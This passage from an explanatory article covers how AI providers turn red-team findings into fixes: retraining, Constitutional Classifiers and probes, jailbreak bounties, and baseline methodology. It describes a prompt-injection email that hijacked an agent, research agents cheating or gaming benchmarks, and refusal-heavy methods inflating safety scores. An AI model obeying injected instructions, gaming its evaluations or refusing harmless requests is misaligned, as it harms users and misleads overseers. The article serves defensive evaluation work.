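The comparison is also weak because Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in much more than this training, and the team suspects that its greater ability to follow instructions made some attacks easier. The retraining might therefore have helped more than the figures imply, but nobody can separate the two effects without a version of Gemini 2.5 that skipped it. The evidence on helpfulness is also thin. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote on models' answers, level with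 other leading models. But we can learn little from that score about whether the agent now refuses to forward an email that its user wants forwarded.

OpenAI uses a more continuous version of the cycle for Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to hijack the agent. The attacker can test an attack in a simulator, see the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack several times before finalizing it. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its own attacker will find weaknesses before they do. In one successful attack, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, and a malicious email in the inbox caused it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

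OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that currently succeed, and the attacker starts work on the new version. In December 2025 the company announced that it had given all Atlas users a version trained this way, after the attacker discovered a new class of attacks. Some discoveries also led to changes in monitoring or in the agent's standing instructions. Of the methods discussed here, this one does the most to keep the attacker up to date, but it has the least published evidence. OpenAI did not report attack success rates before or after the update, describe a held-out test, or say whether the agent had become worse at ordinary tasks. It said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

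### Letting AI agents search for the fix

In all of these cases people chose the training method, although A3's agent adjusted its settings and the mix of examples. In an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), AI agents chose the method. They worked on ten kinds of failure in small open models, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception and sycophancy. For each kind, a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and each team had up to 48 hours.

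A separate program scored each retrained model on three to five benchmarks for the failure. For a benchmark on which a perfect model scores 100%, it calculated

share of the gap closed = (new score − baseline) / (100% − baseline).

A model that behaves well in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards has closed half the gap to 100%, because its failures have fallen from 60% to 30%. The program then combined the benchmarks using a geometric mean. Because this multiplies together the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

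The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). They closed 67% for jailbreaks and 79% for prompt injection. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Some of these benchmarks were fairly close to the originals, such as new games from the same collection. Others were quite different, such as the one for prompt injection, which required the model to use tools.

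The benchmarks stayed the same throughout, so the agents did not face an updated attacker. Chen and colleagues partly made up for this at the end by testing with Petri, a tool in which another AI model invents new scenarios and adapts over several messages. The retrained models did better than the originals on almost every failure and conversation length. But when the researchers looked more closely at deception and prompt injection, methods from the middle of the agents' leaderboard already achieved most of the improvement under Petri. For deception, a mid-ranked method did about as well as the winning one. That comparison covered only four methods for each failure, but it is a reason not to read too much into the last few points of a benchmark score.

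The ability to follow instructions probably suffered. The study rejected any method that clearly damaged general knowledge, arithmetic or the ability to follow instructions such as formatting rules. But scores on the instructions test fell for all ten failures, and by between 9.5 and 12 percentage points for five of them, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. These methods passed because the test had only 200 prompts and could not reliably detect a fall smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the falls could be chance, but it is hard to attribute all ten to chance. For prompt injection, a possible explanation is that a model that learns to ignore an attacker's instructions also ignores some of its user's.

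Chen and colleagues also tested agents that had only one benchmark to improve. A team working on a single prompt injection benchmark closed 71% of the gap on it. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and −12% on a third, where it made the model slightly worse. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark achieved almost no average improvement on the tests they had not seen.

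Much of the apparent progress on single benchmarks came from refusing more. On HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed a check for false refusals closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those that passed. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests. Refusing more also raised safety scores when agents worked on ten failures at once in a much larger model. The check for false refusals accounted for 69 of the 73 rejected versions, and the best rejected version scored more than twice as high for safety as the best accepted one. Without that check, the study would have reported a much larger safety gain for a less useful model.

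These results also bear on how far a provider should trust an automated fix. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an AI agent's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Chen and colleagues reply in effect that their tasks are safer to automate because a benchmark decides whether a fix works. That reasoning is fair for failures that people already know how to measure, but the agents also found the benchmarks' weak spots, and the researchers caught the excessive refusals only because they had thought to measure them. The researchers also flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods as cheating, mostly for rerunning the same model in the hope of a better score by chance. None of the 39 was among the methods the study reported.

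Twenty-eight safety researchers submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

In a final experiment closer to real product development, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the retrained model reached an alignment score of 65% using only about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. Both scores come from the same kind of Petri audit that Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve results on, so this experiment is weaker evidence of general improvement than the held-out tests on the small models.

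### Why a retrained model can still fail

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and training changes those probabilities. Retraining makes a refusal more likely and the forbidden answer less likely, at least for prompts similar to the training examples. But the probability of the forbidden answer seldom reaches zero, and the knowledge behind it remains in the model. If retraining reduces an attack's success rate from 50% to 1% per try, a fiftyfold improvement, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

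The change is also uneven. After retraining, Gemini resisted almost all hidden instructions padded with random text but remained vulnerable to some written in ordinary language, evidently because the training examples prepared it better for the first kind of attack.

Developers can try to remove the knowledge itself, a technique called unlearning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) calls this approach exploratory and warns that someone may be able to restore the knowledge by training the model on a small dataset.

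Retraining is therefore a good response to failures that are common but individually not too serious, such as giving in to a mistaken user. Reducing these from 68% to 42% of cases is worth doing even though many remain. Retraining alone is a poor response when a single successful attack could be disastrous, such as one that obtains instructions for making a weapon. The provider then also needs another safeguard, such as a filter or a limit on who can use the model.

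Retraining is also the wrong tool when the fault is outside the model, as when an email assistant can send messages without asking. Atlas asks its user to confirm certain actions, such as purchases and emails, so the user can stop a mistake that training failed to prevent. And if a model loses other abilities easily, as Llama-3.1-8B did, retraining the finished model may do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding the safety examples to the model's general training instead.

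Sometimes a much simpler change helps more than retraining. When Shi and colleagues added a warning to the prompt telling the older Gemini 2.0 not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate with the calendar tool was 10.8%. For the retrained Gemini 2.5 without the warning, it was 94.6%. With both retraining and the warning, it was 6.2%, so retraining still helped. The warning has a drawback, however, because users sometimes want their assistant to share private information with people they trust.

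## Building filters from findings

Retraining alone is not enough for dangers such as weapons instructions, so Anthropic also relies on filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which it has described in unusual detail. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain that the company first tried training a model on attacks that had succeeded. The model didn't reliably apply what it had learned in new settings, such as when a request moved from ordinary text to computer code.

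Anthropic built the filters mainly to stop universal jailbreaks that extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An amateur trying to make such a weapon would need detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions, and could not easily tell when an answer was wrong. A jailbreak that worked once would not help much, but a universal one would in effect give that person a model without safeguards.

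### From written rules to a trained filter

The process starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include explaining high-school chemistry. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted list essential for keeping false refusals down.

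A language model without safety training then writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any refusals. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new ones. Finally, the team adds ordinary harmless questions and answers from contractors.

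A red-team finding may, for example, reveal a missing rule or provide a new style of attack for the software to imitate. The team can then generate examples and retrain the filter without collecting thousands of real attacks by hand. Sharma and colleagues found that, at the same rate of false refusals, filters generally caught more attacks when they were larger or were trained on more examples or more kinds of rewriting.

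The 2025 version used two language models fine-tuned as filters. The input filter checked the user's question. The output filter read the answer as the model wrote it and, after each token (a word or part of a word), estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate rose above a set threshold, the system cut the answer off. Users could therefore start reading immediately instead of waiting for a check on the whole answer, but a single false alarm could cut off a harmless answer partway through.

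### Three tests of the 2025 version

Anthropic tested this version with a private bounty, an automated test and a public challenge. All three results appear under the name Constitutional Classifiers, but they don't describe the same system.

In the bounty, 183 active participants tried to find a single jailbreak that would get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about weapons. They could earn up to $15,000. An automated judge counted an answer if it had at least half as much relevant detail as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a plausible range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400, which is why they usually say "over 3,000 hours". None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the judge required as much detail as the typical answer without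 safeguards, no report answered more than five.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. Several other reports scored highly by exploiting the judge, for instance with very long answers that collected points through volume.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated how useful partial success would be to an attacker. At about the best participant's success rate, an attacker would have a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step of a process. If the steps were independent, the chance of getting detailed answers about every step of a ten-step process would be only 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). The team presents its model as an illustration, since real steps are neither independent nor equally difficult.

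The main problem with the bounty result is that this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The test showed that filters could withstand a great deal of human effort to bypass them if false refusals hardly mattered.

For the automated test, Anthropic trained new filters on a smaller model, expanded the list of permitted content and adjusted the thresholds. These filters covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic then generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, some using methods absent from the filters' training. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude without filters and 4.4% with them. The filters increased computation by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so it probably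 affected chemists and chemistry students disproportionately.

The 86% starting point partly reflects how the team chose the attacks. It discarded prompts that failed to produce harmful answers from a model without safety training, so the remaining prompts were unusually effective. On a sample of prompts from the bounty, Claude without filters gave harmful answers only about 14% of the time, because participants had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the filters. The prototype filters reduced that rate to 0.5%. This 28-fold reduction is proportionally larger than the one in the automated test, but the rate fell by only about 13.5 percentage points, compared with almost 82 in that test.

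In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants who passed at least one question and estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours in total. Four participants got through all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had found a borderline one.

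The challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automated judge whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, so participants could keep working on the same weaknesses.

None of the three tests showed that a single Anthropic system blocked 95% of attacks, hardly affected ordinary users and withstood thousands of hours of human attack, though someone who combined the best results could easily conclude that one did. The prototype that withstood the bounty was impractical to deploy, and the 95% figure for its more practical successor came from generated prompts. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later added to the confusion by citing the fall from 86% to 4.4% and then mentioning "a bug bounty program" that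 found one universal jailbreak. That program appears to be the public challenge.

### Reading the question and answer together

In January 2026 Anthropic described a second version, after further testing had exposed a weakness in using separate filters for questions and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks in which the harm could be seen only when the question and answer were read together, so an output filter that checked only the answer could not detect it.

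These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, but its accuracy fell to 49% with one of the attacks and 32.3% with another. An attacker would therefore get less reliable answers, which offers some protection. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find another that reduces accuracy less.

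Anthropic's solution was an exchange filter, which checks the question first and then monitors the answer together with the question. The team did not need to train a special filter for this, because its existing input filter also worked well on whole exchanges. Testers found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often as with separate filters. However, the exchange filter needed about 50% more computation than the separate filters, because a larger model processed the answers as well as the questions.

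### Checking everything cheaply and some things carefully

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running the best filter on all of them wastes computation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a cascade, in which a small filter checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate filter. A false alarm from the small filter uses some extra computation but does not by itself lead to a refusal, so the team could make the small filter very sensitive.

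The small filter needed about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one, and about 10% of traffic went on to the large one. If running the large filter on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes about 0.33 for the small filter and 0.10 for the large one, or 0.43 in total. With newer underlying models and other engineering improvements, the whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange filter. OpenAI has used a similar two-step arrangement, but its first filter checks whether the content concerns biology, while Anthropic's looks for likely jailbreaks.

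In this cascade the small filter accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost, so the team next replaced it with something cheaper. As a language model produces text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. These numbers contain information about the conversation, and the model has to calculate them anyway. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

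probability of harm = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate filter.

The probe was hard to train because each training example had one label for the whole exchange, but the probe had to make a judgment at every token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm for the shared paragraph, even though it is harmless. The team instead gave the most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm, so a harmless beginning counted for little. It also averaged the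 probe's scores over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd word would not be enough to flag an exchange.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human red teaming, the probe almost matched the larger of the two separate filters, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and this filter tended to make different mistakes, and combining their scores worked better than using either alone. The final system therefore checks every exchange with the probe and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter. It scores those exchanges by combining both results, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the filter. The system needs about one-fortieth of the computation of the first exchange filter, and Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

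### Choosing a threshold

A filter scores each request, and the system blocks those that score above a threshold the provider sets. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, so a provider can make the same filter look much safer or much less annoying by changing the threshold.

For the automated test in 2025, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two filters and kept the one that caught the most attacks within set limits on false refusals. Under one limit, false refusals could rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT. They appear to have chosen the thresholds using the same collection of jailbreaks that supplied the final test, which may have made the 4.4% slightly too favorable. The effect is probably small because they had only two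 thresholds to adjust.

A threshold that works on a public dataset may behave differently on a provider's own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set both the separate filters and the exchange filter to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On Anthropic's traffic, both refused less than expected, but the separate filters refused 0.073% of queries, almost twice the exchange filter's 0.038%.

A provider can discover such differences before they affect anyone by running a new filter in shadow deployment, where it records what it would have blocked in real traffic without changing what users see. Anthropic ran the final system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. The company describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. That share would include any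 correct refusals, so the rate of false refusals should be somewhat lower.

A shadow deployment is less useful for finding missed attacks. Staff can check the logged flags for false alarms, but harmful exchanges that the filter missed look like all the other unflagged exchanges. The provider still needs red teaming to find them.

Anthropic also says the final system's 0.05% refusal rate is 87% lower than the original system's, using the 0.38 percentage points from 2025 as its baseline. That figure was an increase in refusals across 5,000 conversations, too small to distinguish from chance. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design on real traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries, which would make the drop about 32%. The final system refused slightly more often than the exchange filter or the first cascade did.

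Anthropic made a very different choice for Claude Fable 5, a more capable model launched in June 2026. It widened what it calls the "safety margin", the probably harmless requests it blocks as a precaution, compared with earlier models. It trains the model's cybersecurity filters to distinguish four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as fixing known flaws in code. The requests blocked as a precaution are mostly low-risk ones that both attackers and defenders might make.

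Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology requests. A request that triggers a filter is sent to a less capable model instead of being refused. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch in Fable's first days.

Anthropic then used the false refusals to improve the filter, much as it uses successful attacks. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the filter. In its tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often. It says the new filter still generally catches harmful and risky research requests, but it gives no before-and-after figures for those, so readers can't tell how much of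 the drop came from a more accurate filter and how much from a narrower margin. Professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology remained blocked.

### How often testers broke each system

Cunningham and colleagues used human red teams to compare four systems. They counted a serious vulnerability whenever an attack got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would provide. They then divided that count by the number of queries the testers sent.

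| System | Model it guarded | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries from testers | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Share of real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange filter | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
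| Cascade with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The vulnerability rate fell by a factor of about 3.7 from the separate filters to the final system, though the counts are so small that chance could explain some of the differences. The reduction in compute is much clearer. The two-stage cascade, for instance, had almost exactly the same vulnerability rate as the exchange filter but used less than a fifth of the compute.

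The systems also faced different conditions. For the last two, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with the scoring criteria and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. Better information and more money should have helped the testers, in which case the table understates the improvement. But Anthropic also reduced the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which could have discouraged people from submitting attacks that counted as serious vulnerabilities but weren't universal. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

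These rates measure how many queries testers sent for each vulnerability they found, not how likely an attack is to succeed. In the case of one vulnerability per 198,000 queries, most of the queries were failed experiments on the way to a working attack. Once someone finds such an attack, they can reuse it until Anthropic blocks it. The rate also depends on how the testers work. A tester who uses software to send thousands of slightly different prompts may find the same vulnerability as a patient expert but use many more queries, which makes the system look far more secure.

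The time testers needed is easier to interpret, although they reported it themselves. Against the separate filters, they found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions, taking an average of 27 hours each. Against the exchange filter, they found only one, which took 100 hours. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on every question in the 2025 bounty, but the prototype in that test refused 44% of ordinary traffic. The separate-filter design was far easier to break at a threshold suitable for real users.

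No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, meaning one that got it to answer every question in as much detail as a model without safeguards. According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The 0.00878 rate excludes their successes, which matter at least as much as the rate because a well-funded attacker may resemble those experts more than a typical bounty participant.

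Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability, but no jailbreak that met the half-detail standard on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues report no result for outside experts against this version. The final system is probably the strongest of the four, but it also received the fewest queries.

### Updating a filter after an attack

Someone will eventually get past any filter, so a provider also needs to fix weaknesses quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a filter could learn to block a whole family of attacks from only a few examples. For each of six jailbreak strategies, they gave the defender as few as one successful example. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each strategy, aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers used these to update the defence.

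In a comparison of five ways to turn red-team findings into defenses, retraining an input filter worked best. With one real example of each attack strategy, it cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6%, and that of variants the defender had not seen by 93.6%. Both figures are averages across GPT-4o and two small open models, one from Meta and one from Mistral.

When the researchers retrained the filter only on the original examples, repeated many times, about 12% of attacks across both test sets still succeeded. With the full set of generated imitations, about 1.3% did. Simple text-matching rules worked well on similar attacks but lost much more of their effect on the variants, presumably because they depended more on exact wording.

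The 15-fold figure is more relevant to a provider than the 240-fold one, since attackers change their methods after a fix. But the researchers chose the variants in advance, and all of them came from the same six strategies. A real attacker could study the updated filter and try something completely different. Refusals of harmless requests barely rose on WildChat, but this may understate the filter's effect on other conversations, because it was trained on harmless questions from WildChat.

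Peng and colleagues also point out that rapid response requires the provider to notice an attack. It suits cases where an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the provider may be able to block the jailbreak before the attacker finishes. It is much less suitable when one answer can do serious harm.

Later studies give more reason to keep filters up to date. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested LlamaGuard-8B, an open filter from Meta, and found that it caught 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts. On three kinds of jailbreak not part of its training, it caught 50%, 20% and 12%. The test used only 100 original prompts, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

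*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a similar method that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, uses commercially. Staff begin an update when they confirm either a new jailbreak technique or a harmful topic missing from the filter's training data. One AI agent then writes training examples, and another checks them against the original evidence. To find missing topics, the system looks for conversations that are unusually different from everything in the training data. This search found requests for help running gambling operations. Their wording was ordinary, so a search for jailbreaks alone could have missed them.

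Anthropic made this kind of urgent update in mid-2026, after a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new filter blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". Like Peng's 240-fold figure, this figure does not cover new variants.

Anthropic has since tried to find new attacks and misuse sooner. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prompts Claude to assess each conversation for possible harm immediately after it replies. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger filter classified as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. These percentages measure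 agreement with the stronger filter, so they don't account for harm that the filter missed.

A 1% false alarm rate would be 20 times the share of traffic that the final Constitutional Classifiers system flagged. That rate is more tolerable for selecting conversations to review than for blocking them. The assessment also comes too late to stop the reply it evaluates. It is mainly useful for finding what the other filters missed. Anthropic says that since June the assessment has exposed large-scale misuse that other methods did not find and has helped improve the other filters.

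Anthropic has also automated more of the search for jailbreaks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a February 2026 goal to build an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with bounties it ran against its biological weapons filters between April and September, and declared the goal complete in October.

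## Choosing the benchmark and taking a baseline before the fix

Anthropic's filters produced quite different results in a bounty, an automated test and a public challenge, partly because each test had its own questions, attackers and scoring. A provider that wants to know whether a fix has worked should settle all three before building it. Otherwise it may report whichever test the fix did best on, even with no intent to mislead.

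### What to decide before building the fix

The provider starts with the harm it wants to prevent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which summarises a paper from February 2025, advises developers to rewrite their usage policies as requirements for their guardrails. For example, a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the guardrails prevent them from doing so. A test can show that a guardrail has failed such a requirement. For the email assistant that followed instructions in hidden text, the requirement might be that no summary contains a link the user can't see in the original message. This requirement is much narrower than "resists prompt injection", and passing a test of it would be no evidence that the assistant won't forward private messages to a stranger.

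The provider next decides which attacker to test against. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a hypothetical developer worried about novices who want to cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and a serious attempt as one that lasts more than two weeks. The red team should have at least the skill and resources of these people. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers go further and keep the test conservative by giving testers things a real attacker would lack, such as higher query limits or even the model's weights. In the email case, a scammer who opens an account and practises on his own inbox is a much stronger attacker than one who never sees the assistant's summaries. Since anyone can open an account, the provider should test against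 the stronger attacker.

The provider can then choose the test requests. In Clymer and colleagues' example, specialists in the harm write a set of requests that covers the likely routes to it. The testers may attempt these in any order and word them however they like, so the goals stay the same before and after the fix while the attacks can change. A benchmark that also fixes the wording is cheaper to run but measures resistance only to that wording.

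The mix of requests also affects the result. Suppose an unguarded model answers every question in a set of 90 fairly harmless chemistry questions and 10 dangerous ones. A filter that blocks only the 90 fairly harmless questions reduces the number of answers by 90%. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* therefore recommends reporting results separately for each category of biological risk, along with how often the guardrails block harmless prompts.

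The judge needs a written standard for success. In Clymer and colleagues' paper, the developer scores each response from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without guardrails. Suppose a fix lowers the typical score from 0.9 to 0.4. If the provider counts anything above 0.5 as a successful attack, the success rate falls from nearly 100% to nearly zero. If it averages the scores, the reduction is 56%. Both methods are reasonable, but the provider has to choose one before it sees the results.

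The provider also needs to check the judge against human ratings of both the old and the new system, because a fix can change how a model writes as well as what it reveals. If the retrained model explains its refusals at length, a judge that reacts to dangerous-sounding words may mark more of those refusals as successful attacks, making the fix look worse than it is.

Providers also have to decide whether to test the model alone or with all its guardrails. The Frontier Model Forum recommends both, since testing one guardrail at a time shows engineers where a weakness is, while testing them together can expose failures that no single test would find. Engineers can't get the combined failure rate by multiplying the separate ones. If a model refuses 900 of 1,000 attacks and a filter catches 900 of the same 1,000, the two together might let through anywhere from none to 100. Multiplying gives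 about 10, which would be right if the model and the filter failed independently, but attackers look for prompts that defeat both.

Account bans are awkward to include in such a test, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues propose telling testers when the system would have banned them and adding a time penalty instead. A separate team would set the penalty by measuring how long a banned person needs to get past the identity checks and open a new account. GovAI notes that providers often sell the same model with different guardrails on different platforms, so a result for one version may not apply to another.

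### Deciding what would be enough

Finally, the provider has to decide what result would be good enough. This is hard to decide from an attack success rate alone. A 5% success rate per attempt may mean weeks of work for someone who types each prompt by hand, but only a few minutes for someone whose software retries automatically.

Clymer and colleagues instead ask how much time the guardrails add to an attacker's work. Suppose a harmful project would take a novice 20 weeks without AI and 12 weeks with an unguarded model. If getting past the guardrails takes 3 weeks altogether, the novice still saves 5 weeks by using the model. If it takes 10 weeks, the project would be quicker without the model.

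Their full method replaces these single numbers with curves. One curve gives a novice's chance of success after a given amount of time, and another shows how long would-be attackers are willing to keep trying. A third, based on the red team's results, shows how many of the harmful requests testers got the system to fulfill after a given time spent evading the guardrails. The developer uses these curves to estimate expected harm, and doesn't release the system if the estimate is above a threshold it set in advance.

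This is the clearest account of how to get from a red-team result to a decision, but much of it rests on judgment. The developer chooses the threshold, and experts estimate how many people would try to cause harm and how persistent they would be. The estimate also depends on the red team being more capable than the attackers it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues developed the method for an imaginary company, so they have not shown that the estimates would be accurate for a real one. Still, when a provider writes down its assumptions, critics can dispute specific ones.

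For most findings, a much simpler standard is enough. The email provider might require that the scammer's link appear in no more than 2% of summaries when the attacker gets ten tries, and that summaries of harmless messages leave out legitimate requests no more often than before. It should write down both limits before the engineers start work.

### Running the baseline again

A red team's log of successful attacks looks like a convenient baseline because the provider already has the prompts and every one of them worked. If the provider reruns them after the fix and only 20% succeed, it could report an 80% improvement.

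An attack's recorded success rate can fall even if nobody has changed the system, because model outputs are partly random. Suppose a red team tries 1,000 prompts, each of which works one time in five. About 200 succeed, and the team keeps those. When it tries the 200 again on the same system, about 40 succeed, because each still works one time in five. The recorded success rate has fallen from 100% to 20% only because the team threw away the prompts that failed the first time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

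Real collections contain both reliable and unreliable prompts. If a prompt succeeds with probability p, it has a probability p of entering the collection and then a probability p of working on the retest. On an unchanged system, the expected success rate is therefore

retest rate = (average of p²) / (average of p),

where the averages are over all the prompts the team originally tried. If 100 of the 1,000 prompts work 90% of the time and the other 900 work 10% of the time, the team keeps about 90 of each kind. On the retest, about 81 of the reliable prompts work and 9 of the unreliable ones, which is 50%. A provider that compared this with the log would think it had halved the problem.

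The error grows if the testers make several attempts and keep any prompt that works at least once. With ten attempts, a prompt that works 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of entering the collection (1 − 0.95¹⁰). It then works 5% of the time on a single retry, which looks like a 95% improvement.

To avoid this, the provider runs the collected prompts again on the old system and uses the new result as the baseline. If 40 of the 200 prompts succeed on the old system and 10 on the fixed one, the reduction is 75%. Comparing the fixed system with the log would have given 95%.

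A single rerun may still be misleading. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance on benchmarks, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers ran each task five times and found that the same AI agent often gets different results on the same task under identical conditions. Repeated runs also show whether a system always fails on the same cases, which engineers can target with a fix, or on different ones each time, which is much harder to diagnose.

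Rerunning the baseline removes the effect of lucky attempts, but it doesn't correct the bias of a test built from one system's weaknesses. For example, an old and a new model might each consistently fail their own set of 100 prompts out of 1,000, with only 10 prompts in both sets. If the provider builds its test from the old model's 100 failures, the old model fails every prompt however often the provider repeats the test, while the new model fails only 10. The new model appears to be 90% better, although the two models fail equally often on the full 1,000 prompts.

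OpenAI's mental health test sets had this problem, because OpenAI built them from cases its existing models had handled badly. Such a set is useful for checking whether a provider has fixed known failures. To estimate the overall improvement, the provider needs prompts it chose without looking at how the old or new system responded. If it has to discard weak prompts, it can use a third system to decide which to keep, as Anthropic did when it kept the jailbreaks that worked on a model without safety training. This raises the jailbreaks' starting success rate but doesn't so obviously favour either system.

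The tests before and after the fix also have to run under the same conditions. A baseline from several months earlier may have used a different judge, system prompt or set of filters. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer updates its model and filters every 24 hours with newly discovered jailbreaks, so even last week's result would be for a different system. The provider therefore needs to keep a working copy of the old version and test both versions in the same period, with the same settings and number of attempts.

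Human testers complicate this further because they learn. If they attack the old system first, they have more experience when they attack the new one, which makes the fix look weaker. If the provider hires a new team for the second test, it can't tell whether the difference comes from the fix or the people. It is better to assign testers at random to the two systems and give them equal time, or to have every tester attack both, with half starting on each.

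### Choosing what to compare the system with

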